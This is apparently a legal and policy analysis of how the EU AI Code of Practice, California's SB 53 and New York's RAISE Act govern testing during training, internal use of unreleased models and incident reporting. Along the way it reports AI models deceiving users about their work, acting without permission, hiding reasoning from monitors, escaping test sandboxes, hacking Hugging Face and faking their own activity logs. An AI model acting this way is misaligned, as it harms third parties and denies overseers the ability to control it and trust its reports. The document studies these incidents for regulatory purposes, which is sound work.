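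The company must include its test results in the Model Report, which is due by the time it places the model on the market. Samwald and colleagues require it to submit all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must also justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, but the company must submit an interim version without delay.

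If the example company releases its model in June, the AI Office may therefore see the day-56 result that month. If the company never releases the model, it never owes a Model Report. It still has to keep track of its key risk decisions and hand over this information on request, but the Office would have to know there was something to ask about.

The Office gets more information once a model is on the market. A signatory must then update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and must outline how it intends to develop the model over the following six months. The Office knows least about the first model from a new pre-training run.

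### The state laws' duty to publish a framework and follow it

California and New York impose the main duty in nearly identical words. Section 22757.12 of California's SB 53, in the text held by the legislative archive AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a frontier AI framework. Section 1421 of New York's RAISE Act, in the State Senate's text, requires the same.

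The framework must cover ten topics. Those that matter most during training are the capability thresholds and how the company tests for them, the safeguards it applies in response to the results, its use of outside assessors, and its security for unreleased weights. The framework must also cover how the company reviews test results when deciding to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally", but the statutes don't list continuing to train among these decisions.

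Neither law sets a capability threshold, orders a halt to training, or fixes a date or frequency for testing. A framework with a single round of tests after training ended could probably satisfy both statutes. The best argument against this reading is that the definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "development", so a company that runs no tests for 87 days has no method of assessing part of the risk its framework is supposed to manage. A court might accept that argument, but it would have to infer a testing schedule from a definition.

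California's legislature knew that SB 53 was a modest law. A State Assembly analysis described it as "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency, and as much narrower than SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) likewise summarises the duty as "greater transparency in defining and assessing catastrophic risk thresholds". The company has to disclose its thresholds, but the state doesn't judge whether they are sensible.

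A company also has no duty to notify either state merely because a model has crossed a threshold. A positive test isn't in itself a critical safety incident, and the periodic risk summaries cover only internal use, so a company whose staff aren't using the model has nothing to send. This fits poorly with the legislature's own findings, in which it praised incident reporting for helping the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public.

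The public may learn of the result when the company deploys the model, because a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results in its transparency report. The company can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It might also summarise only the assessment of the finished model, since neither statute clearly requires it to describe every checkpoint it tested.

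### How "comply with" turns a promise into a duty

The strongest requirement in these sections is that a company "comply with" its own safety framework. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its published safety policy faced embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit over misleading statements. Now the attorney general can seek a civil penalty for failure to follow the framework, without having to show that anyone was hurt or that the model was dangerous.

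Consider two versions of the example company's framework. In one, the company promises to suspend training within 24 hours if any checkpoint can give expert help with a biological weapon, and to resume only after an outside assessor has approved its safeguards. In the other, it promises to "take evaluation results into account in its decisions about training". In both cases, the test on day 56 comes back positive and the company trains for another week.

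The developer has broken the law in California and New York under the first version, but has probably complied under the second if it held a meeting.

This gives companies an obvious incentive to write vaguely. The state can enforce every number, deadline and "will" in the framework, but it won't penalise a company for leaving out an ambitious promise. However, customers, employees and insurers also read the framework, and a signatory of the EU Code needs measurable tiers anyway. If the example company uses one document for both California and the EU, its European commitments could become enforceable in California.

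Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a large developer follows its framework. A developer therefore takes a legal risk if it publishes a strict-sounding framework but applies looser standards in practice, though the prohibition does little about a framework that is openly lax.

### Changing the framework during a run

A company can also change its promise. Both state laws require a large frontier developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval, and the statutes don't specify what counts as a good reason.

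Suppose the example company had published the strict version and, on day 57, one day after the positive test, its management deleted the promise to suspend training. The company would have 30 days to publish the change, until day 87, when the run ends. If it waited until then, the public would learn of the change only when training was over.

It is unclear whether this is lawful. From day 57 to day 87, the company's promise to suspend is still on its website. The attorney general could argue that the company must comply with the framework it has published, so an unpublished amendment changes nothing. The old text might also have become a misleading statement. The company would reply that "within 30 days" only makes sense if the modification already exists, and that a grace period would be pointless if the old promise remained binding until publication. The statutory wording doesn't settle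 the question, but the attorney general's position fits better with a law that relies entirely on publication.

Two other limits apply in either case. First, an amendment on day 57 can't cure a breach on day 56, so a promise with a short deadline is harder to escape than one without. Second, the framework must describe how the company revises it, including any criteria that trigger updates. A company could promise there never to loosen a threshold while it is training a model. Breaking that promise would also be a violation, unless the company had amended it first.

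The Code is stricter on this. A signatory must send the AI Office any updated framework, with an explanation of the change, within five business days of approving it. The new version must still be at least state of the art and show why the risks are acceptable. A company that deleted a risk tier to avoid its requirements would have to explain why the risk had become acceptable when the model had just become more dangerous.

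### "Describes how" and "describes in detail how"

The two state laws differ slightly in what the framework must contain. California requires a framework that "describes how" the company "approaches" each of the ten topics. New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the company "handles" them.

A company can describe its approach to testing in one sentence, by saying that it tests models for dangerous capabilities at appropriate stages of development. That would hardly count as a detailed description of how the company handles testing. Readers would expect such a description to include which abilities the company tests for, roughly when, what score counts as crossing a threshold, and who decides what happens next. The word "handles" also suggests actual practice, whereas an "approach" can be little more than an attitude.

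A more detailed framework contains more commitments that the company can break, so New York's wording may have a larger effect than it appears to. It will also matter in California, assuming a company operating in both states publishes a single framework.

The wording still doesn't oblige the company to have a good policy. A company could describe in detail how it tests its models only once, at the end of training. New York could go further without new legislation, because the new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. The New York State Senate's text gives sending frameworks to the office as one example. This power would seem to cover a rule requiring notice when a model crosses one of the company's own thresholds, but it would be a much harder basis for ordering the company to stop training, since it concerns reporting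 and publication.

### What happens on day 56

The fortnightly test shows that the example company's model can give expert help with a biological weapon. Under the Code, the company compares the result with its tiers and begins a deeper assessment. It protects the recent checkpoints and works out whether the risk of further development is acceptable. If it isn't, the company can't continue the run unchanged. It may have to revise its framework and send the new version to the AI Office, but it doesn't have to report the test result yet.

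In California and New York, the company must do what it promised in its own framework. If the framework requires a suspension, the company must suspend training. If it requires only a committee review, training can continue during the review. Neither state requires the company to report the test result that day.

If the company had relied only on the fourfold rule, it would face the same duties on day 87, with a finished model. Finding out late would not have broken the law in the two states, as long as the company's framework provided for tests on days 3, 12 and 46 and the company carried them out. The states can mostly check only whether the company kept to its testing schedule, but under the EU rules the AI Office can question the schedule itself. It could argue that a schedule that left the model untested from day 46 to day 87 was never "appropriate", especially for a company whose safety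 margin was supposed to allow for sudden improvements in the model.

### OpenAI's two Astra models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have crossed a capability threshold before release. In August 2026, OpenAI said after internal evaluations that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, as its voluntary Preparedness Framework required.

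Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on stronger monitoring and containment at all stages of training. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, this meant that with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By the release, the company had introduced stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints for its internal work.

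SB 53 was already in force and required OpenAI to follow the framework it published under that law. If that framework is the Preparedness Framework, slowing down was a legal duty in California as well as a voluntary commitment. The finding alone did not require OpenAI to notify Cal OES.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release over concerns researchers had raised during internal testing, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

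OpenAI has outlined publicly why it scrapped the release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even where this might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help.

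These are failures of alignment, meaning that the model didn't behave as people wanted. These accounts don't show that it crossed a new capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the two separately, with one chapter on alignment, including tests of deception and of whether the model obeys restrictions, and another on the Preparedness Framework's capability assessments. If OpenAI assessed GPT-6.1 Astra in the same way, the model could have failed the alignment tests without crossing any threshold in the framework. This suggests that OpenAI cancelled the release voluntarily.

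That inference could be wrong. GPT-6 Astra was already at the critical level for cyber capabilities, and OpenAI had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions caused by "misuse or misalignment". A successor with similar hacking skills that was more likely to exceed the limits of its task might not meet the framework's safeguard requirements for that level. Releasing it would then have broken the framework and therefore, probably, SB 53. OpenAI hasn't given this as its reason.

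The Code would also support the decision. OpenAI has signed it and must define tiers for four risks, including loss of control. The tiers may take account of a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. When the risks are unacceptable, the first step Measure 4.2 lists is withholding the model from the market. But the Code may not have influenced the decision, and the press accounts don't mention the Code or any contact with the AI Office.

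California law appears to have required OpenAI to disclose very little. A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it doesn't deploy, and a failed alignment test is not in itself a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act had not taken effect. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because the Journal reported on it and OpenAI chose to explain itself.

It's also unclear whether OpenAI stopped training or using the model. The company said it would focus on making future models safer. Jain, whom Ray quotes, wanted development to be as safe inside the company as it is at release. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) mentions a pause in developing highly capable models while OpenAI examined its safeguards, but describes the pause as separate from the cancelled release.

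## Using an unreleased model inside the company

On day 90, three days after training ends, the example company gives its new model to its engineers. They connect it to the company's code, its internal documents and the system that runs experiments on its chips. The model fixes bugs, analyses results and helps write the training code for its successor. Customers can't use it until June at the earliest.

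Testers can isolate a model and give it fake files, but an assistant that repairs the company's real code needs permission to change it. If the assistant puts a hidden flaw in the training code, the flaw could also affect the next model. Outsiders have little chance of noticing a problem, because no customers are using the model and no independent researchers are examining it. This model can also give expert help with a biological weapon, and any employee with access, or anyone who steals an employee's password, could misuse it.

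### How far ahead the internal models are

The leading companies' best models appear to be well ahead of anything they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The article draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources and gives no figure for the gap. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

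Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. That would make it harder for the public to misuse the models, but as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The companies would also no longer have to make most public disclosures, because the state laws require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model.

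### What the framework must cover

Two of the ten topics in a state-law framework concern internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". There is already evidence of that last risk, as Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given their monitors a misleading account of it.

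Neither state defines "extensively". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which compares the state laws with the AI Act, criticises both states for leaving such boundaries undefined. The number of employees with access is a poor measure for AI because each employee can run many copies of the model. If five engineers each run 200 copies around the clock, the copies work 24,000 hours a day, as much as 3,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Permissions also matter, because a single copy that can edit the company's monitoring software may be more dangerous than a thousand that can only answer questions. A useful framework would set limits on users, copies and permissions, but a company could also leave the word undefined, as the legislatures did.

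The word "extensively" appears only in the clause about the decision. If the example company gives the model to 20 engineers and calls this a trial, it can argue that it has not yet decided to use the model extensively. But the trial's risks are still risks from internal use, so the company must manage them as its framework describes.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, reads the clause on decisions more strictly. On this reading, before a company uses a model extensively, the framework must explain what assessments and safeguards are in place and why the company considers them adequate. The statute seems to require only a general description of how the company approaches its reviews, which the company can write once, years before it has the model. The company need not publish any record of its decision on day 90.

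OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, applies its risk process to externally deployed models and, "in some cases", to internal models for risks from circumventing oversight. This scope is narrow, because the statute gives circumvention as only one example of the risks from internal use. As written, the scope leaves out other risks, such as an employee using an internal model to plan a biological attack. A later passage suggests that the company's practice is broader, because it allows OpenAI to approve a model for "continued development and internal use" when the remaining risk is acceptable.

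OpenAI keeps this document separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, so SB 53 doesn't automatically enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. This weakens the case that California law required the company to slow GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, though the passage on approving continued development might still have required it to do so.

Other frameworks suggest a broader scope is practical. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53 and similar laws, covers sabotage by AI as well as loss of control. A framework document hosted by METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, applies to models a developer will "develop, make available on the market, or use" and has a separate section on reports about internal use.

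### "Any assessment", every three months

Internal use also triggers the only regular reports to the authorities about a model's dangers before release. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES quarterly summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". New York requires them to send the same summaries to the new office in its Department of Financial Services.

The two states differ on who controls the schedule. In California the developer may specify another "reasonable" schedule and tell Cal OES in writing. If the example company chose to report every six months, Cal OES would have to argue that this was unreasonable, and the statute contains no test for that. In New York the developer can only request a different schedule, which applies only if the office agrees. The company could therefore be reporting on the same model four times a year in New York and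 twice a year in California.

The developer must summarise "any" assessment it makes, but the clause doesn't set a date for making one. The law firm Covington notes on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that SB 53 "does not expressly require" large developers to assess catastrophic risk at all.

That is right about the express wording, but a company probably still has to make some assessments. The statute defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the company must comply with its own framework. A framework that never led to an assessment would hardly meet that definition. But the company decides when to assess, so if its framework provides for one assessment a year, three of its four quarterly summaries could be empty.

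An assessment that finds no material risk probably still counts as an assessment "of catastrophic risk". SB 53 requires Cal OES to set up a channel for summaries of assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", and a company can assess that potential and find it low. One could argue otherwise, because the statute defines catastrophic risk as material.

The assessment must also concern risk from *internal use*. The example company may spend weeks assessing what would happen if the public got hold of a model with biological expertise, but none of that work belongs in the summary. For internal use, it might conclude that the risk is low because it has vetted its engineers and logs everything they ask. Neither law lists what a summary must contain, so the company could perhaps report that conclusion in a paragraph without describing the model's biological expertise. If it did so to hide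 that expertise, it would risk breaching the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Do training and testing count as internal use?

Engineers who use a finished model for their daily work are clearly using it internally. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic interpreted the summaries as covering "the use of internally-deployed models". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a chapter on the equivalent question in EU law, defines internal deployment as making a model available for use within the company that developed it.

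Inside Global Tech suggests instead that "internal use" may refer to updates or modifications of a model. This seems unlikely, because SB 53 elsewhere calls updates substantially modified versions, and an update has no obvious connection to a model evading oversight inside the company.

Training probably does not count as internal use. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, which suggests they are different. During pre-training, the model is only learning to predict text, and nobody is asking it to do anything for the company.

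The same list suggests that testing is part of development, but there is a decent argument that internal testing counts as "internal use." The definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to a third party for use, with an exception for development and evaluation. The legislature would hardly have needed that exception if evaluating a model were never a way of using it, and "internal use" has no such exception.

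Practical considerations also favour counting some tests as internal use. An agent that spends two days in a test environment with tools and a network connection can cause much the same trouble as one doing paid work. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in testing, and California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. If testing isn't internal use, OpenAI would not have had to cover its risks in a quarterly summary either.

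OpenAI's lobbying is weak evidence for the narrow reading. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation. The evidence is weak because a company can ask for a clearer rule even if it believes the current one already requires that monitoring.

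The most workable test is probably whether the company wants the output for some purpose other than studying or improving that same model. A checkpoint that solves practice problems during reinforcement learning is in training. The company is using the checkpoint if it has the checkpoint write practice problems for a different model, or if a tester asks the checkpoint to fix a real bug and the company keeps the fix. A model can therefore be in training and in internal use in the same week, and the company could be using it long before day 90 without having announced a launch to its staff.

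If testing counts as use, an assessment of the risks of testing the model after day 56 would belong in the example company's next quarterly summary, even though no engineer had yet used the model for work.

### Contractors and the public transparency report

A company owes the transparency report only when it deploys a model to a third party. Training a model and testing it in-house don't involve a third party, so they don't trigger the report. The company's own employees don't count as third parties either, so they could use the model extensively every day for two years without the company owing the public a report.

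Contractors are harder to classify because neither law defines "third party". If the example company hires a freelance programmer who works on its systems, under its instructions and with a company account, the natural reading is that the company is using the model through the programmer, which would be internal use and not deployment. If it hires a firm to grade the model's answers or attack its safeguards, the firm is clearly a third party, but the exception for developing and evaluating applies.

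If a company gives an unreleased model to an outside accounting firm to use on the firm's own premises in preparing the company's tax return, this looks like deployment even though the public has no access. The firm is a separate business, and preparing a tax return doesn't develop or evaluate the model. The company should therefore publish its report before giving the firm the model. Otherwise a developer could give its model to a hundred suppliers without publishing a report by calling them all contractors.

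The laws also don't make clear whether affiliates (companies under common control) are third parties, although both count affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large. If affiliates aren't third parties, a developer owned by a conglomerate could share an unreleased model with tens of thousands of people in sister companies without publishing a report. New York's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which gives some support to treating the whole group as one developer. California's definitions don't include that phrase.

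### What the EU's Code asks

The Code is stricter than the state laws about the decision to use a model. Measure 4.2 requires the risks to be acceptable for using a model as well as developing it, even if the use isn't extensive. On day 90 the example company therefore needs a decision that its safeguards are adequate for engineers working with this model. The state laws only require it to follow whatever review its framework describes.

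The company could also set a trigger point for the day when staff get access to the model. The Code's security precautions against insiders, including the model itself, matter more once the model is allowed to work on the company's own systems.

But the Code has no equivalent of the quarterly summary. The AI Office doesn't automatically hear when staff start using a model, and the Model Report isn't due until the model reaches the market. Recital 97's exemption for internal processes has limits, so in some cases internal use may count as placing a model on the market. The report would then be due before any customer had access. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* calls the Act's application to internal deployment "an open question".

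### Who gets to read the summaries

The public can't obtain the summaries from either state, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act and New York exempts them from its equivalent law. Within Cal OES, only staff with a "specific need to know" may see them. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the California bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments, but amendments removed that requirement.

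Some secrecy is reasonable, because a frank summary might explain how a model got around the company's monitoring, which would interest anyone hoping to steal the model or copy its method. But the secrecy also covers routine facts, such as how many companies have filed.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, so a developer on the default schedule would have sent about three summaries by early December. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for Cal OES's reporting portal, says that developers can submit them confidentially. It does not say how many have been filed or what they contain, and no figures appear to be public elsewhere. Cal OES must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents from 2027, but the report does not have to mention the summaries. SB 53 does not prevent a developer from publishing its own summaries.

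New York's office has more freedom to use the summaries it receives. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's statute expressly allows Cal OES to forward incident reports and employees' reports, but does not include the summaries in that permission. New York's annual report, which starts in 2028, can also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use the report to publish the number of companies that had filed summaries, or an anonymized account of the risks they described.

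*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks, with government bodies able to verify what companies claim. The summaries do more to provide evidence than to allow verification, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand the full assessment behind a summary. An official who suspected that a summary understated the risks could ask for more information, but the company might refuse.

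### When the state learns what the model can do

If the training run began on 1 February 2027, day 89 is 30 April. The company sends both states its first quarterly summary that day, and writes that it has nothing to summarise because no staff have used the model. (This assumes testing isn't internal use.) Its engineers get access the next morning, and the company finishes its assessment of internal use the same day, taking into account the biological ability it found on day 56.

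The next summary is due on 30 July, day 180. By then the model will have had the ability for 130 days, the company will have known about it for 124, and engineers will have worked with the model for three months. This delay does not breach the reporting clause.

If the company had finished the assessment on day 88, it should have included it in the summary on day 89, because an assessment made before staff start using a model still concerns the risk from that use. A careful company would have finished by then, since its framework has to describe how it reviews assessments as part of the decision to use a model extensively. But a company that wanted to avoid disclosure could sign the assessment on day 90 and delay reporting it by three months.

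The states might learn sooner from the company's website. If the company releases the model on 15 June, day 135, its transparency report, possibly redacted, is due by then, 45 days before the confidential summary.

If the company decides the model is too dangerous to release, it publishes no transparency report, and both states wait until day 180. On a six-month schedule, California would wait until 30 October, day 272.

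## Reporting an incident that happens during training or testing

Quarterly summaries are too slow for an emergency. If a model breaks into another company's computers, the authorities will want to know within days. The state laws and the EU's Code therefore each include a separate duty to report incidents, but they differ greatly on what counts as an incident.

On day 100, 11 May 2027, the example company is testing how well its new model can hack. The model escapes the test environment, enters the systems of an outside software firm and copies files. Nobody is injured. The company finds out on day 102.

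### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, the State of California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone takes, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

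The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same list. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the Illinois law does too. The duty to report covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

Suppose a criminal gang steals the example company's model, which can give expert help with a biological weapon. Because of the injury requirement, the theft isn't a critical safety incident, and neither law requires a report, until somebody is hurt. Arnold and Llerena point out that a law requiring reports only of mass harm gives the government little information it wouldn't already have.

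Harm from a catastrophic risk presumably has to be catastrophic itself, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. It's hard to say that a risk of killing more than 50 people has materialised when nobody has died. One could still argue that a smaller harm is enough if the event could easily have been much worse, because the text refers only to "harm". New York also excludes losses in share value, so a hack that cut a company's market value by $5 billion wouldn't qualify on that ground alone.

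Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone is harmed, and only if it meets all the conditions for that kind of incident.

### How quickly the states want to know

California requires a developer to report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident", while New York requires a report within 72 hours. The New York period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has.

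That second trigger matters because a company can take a long time to decide whether an event is a critical safety incident. In California, its lawyers could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until they decide that the event qualifies as one. In New York, a company that already knows the facts can't postpone the deadline by delaying that decision.

Both states have a faster rule for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The rule doesn't cover other events, however great the danger. For example, it doesn't apply if a model gets into a hospital's systems without deceiving its developer and no patient has yet come to harm.

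The report can be very short. The developer gives the date, a short and plain statement of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later.

Having to give reasons may discourage companies from reporting in doubtful cases. To report deception, a developer must state in writing that its model deceived it and that the deception demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The public can't obtain the report under either state's public records law, but the attorney general may well read it.

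Members of the public can also file reports, so the victim of a break-in doesn't have to wait for the developer to report it. Officials in both states must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Either state can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is about as strict or stricter, though New York would still require copies of the federal reports.

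### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't turn this into a number of days, but the Code does. Samwald and colleagues set four deadlines for an initial report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
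- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report the incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

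The Code covers cyberattacks much more broadly than the state laws do, because a breach doesn't have to injure anyone or involve deception to be reportable. The company whose weights the gang stole would have five days to tell the AI Office. The same deadline applies if a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

A signatory could argue that it needn't report a hack that caused no other listed harm. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which are much the same as those in the other three categories, and doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations. The AI Office would have good grounds to disagree, because this reading would leave the five-day rule with almost no effect, and a real break-in often exposes personal data or damages property.

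The EU reports also contain more than the state reports. The initial report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, adding a root cause analysis when it has one. It must then send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the reporting provisions in the two state laws include no such assurance.

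A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, requires no report of its own. But a near miss, or an incident involving a competitor's similar model, may oblige a signatory to reassess whether its safety framework is adequate. After the events of July 2026, every signatory with a comparable model arguably had to reassess its own.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the problems began during training. In May and June, some of the company's research models found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet in training environments where OpenAI had allowed neither. One of these models, which OpenAI never intended to release, was mainly responsible for the later Hugging Face incident.

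In July, OpenAI tested several models, including this one and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of very difficult hacking exercises. It had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents running on the models got stuck, looked for answers outside the test environment, and broke into Hugging Face to get them. No human had told them to. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They obtained a limited amount of private data before Hugging Face stopped them.

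Nobody was injured, so the event can't count as stolen weights or loss of control, the two kinds of incident that require death or bodily injury. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control for several days, so if one person had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report it.

A catastrophic risk did not materialise either, because the known damage is far below $1 billion. The attack was the right type of event, though, since the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control.

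### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

Deception comes closest. The research model was presumably a frontier model, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they used deception, because a model can subvert a control by exploiting a flaw in it without deceiving anyone.

In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that it was unclear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers rely on such logs to see what their models have done, so faking them looks very much like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring.

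Commentators disagree about whether the exclusion for evaluations applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

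Arnold and Llerena have the better reading. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. A hacking test isn't designed to elicit that. If the exclusion applied during any test, the legislature could have left out the words about design. The exclusion also can't cover anything the models did during ordinary training in May and June.

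An earlier test of Anthropic's Mythos model fits the exclusion much better. KQED reports that a researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then also found a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape but not for the wider internet access, so it is more doubtful that the exclusion covers that second step.

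The last condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy because the harm fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. They also observe that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions.

But there is a reasonable case on the other side, because the condition concerns risk and could be met without catastrophic harm. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models had reached "critical", the highest cyber danger level in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. In its August account, the company called the incident a "warning shot" and said its models were reaching a level that could allow real loss of control.

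The statute doesn't specify the baseline from which the risk must increase. If the baseline is the developer's estimate from the day before, a model that unexpectedly breaks into a major technology platform has surely raised that estimate. If the baseline is the risk from other frontier models, or if "materially" means that mass casualties have become fairly likely, one break-in is much weaker evidence of a material increase.

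California decided that OpenAI had no duty to report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs 16 days later. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain which condition this incident failed to meet.

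Cal OES's conclusion was defensible on the July evidence, but it looks at least debatable after the August report. The remaining doubt is mainly about catastrophic risk. A developer has to resolve that sort of doubt within 15 days, usually with less information than the investigators had after a month.

### When did OpenAI discover it?

Suppose the incident had been reportable. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a breach but did not know who was behind it. On 19 July, an alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity, and the next day its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July.

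Counted from 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August and the Code's five-day deadline would have been 25 July. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July if the RAISE Act had been in force. OpenAI's public announcement came before all three dates.

OpenAI looks much slower if the reporting period began with the first warning signs. It acknowledges that in late May, about eight weeks before the announcement, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant those observations were. Neither state law specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. The attack on Hugging Face hadn't happened by late May, but the team might already have had evidence of models subverting OpenAI's controls.

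Outsiders haven't resolved whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine that question, and that their review covered only 26 June to 13 July.

Deadlines that start at discovery also do little if the developer isn't monitoring for incidents. OpenAI later found that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running on these tests. The incident-reporting clauses don't require monitoring, although OpenAI has since asked California to add that requirement.

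### The other companies' break-ins

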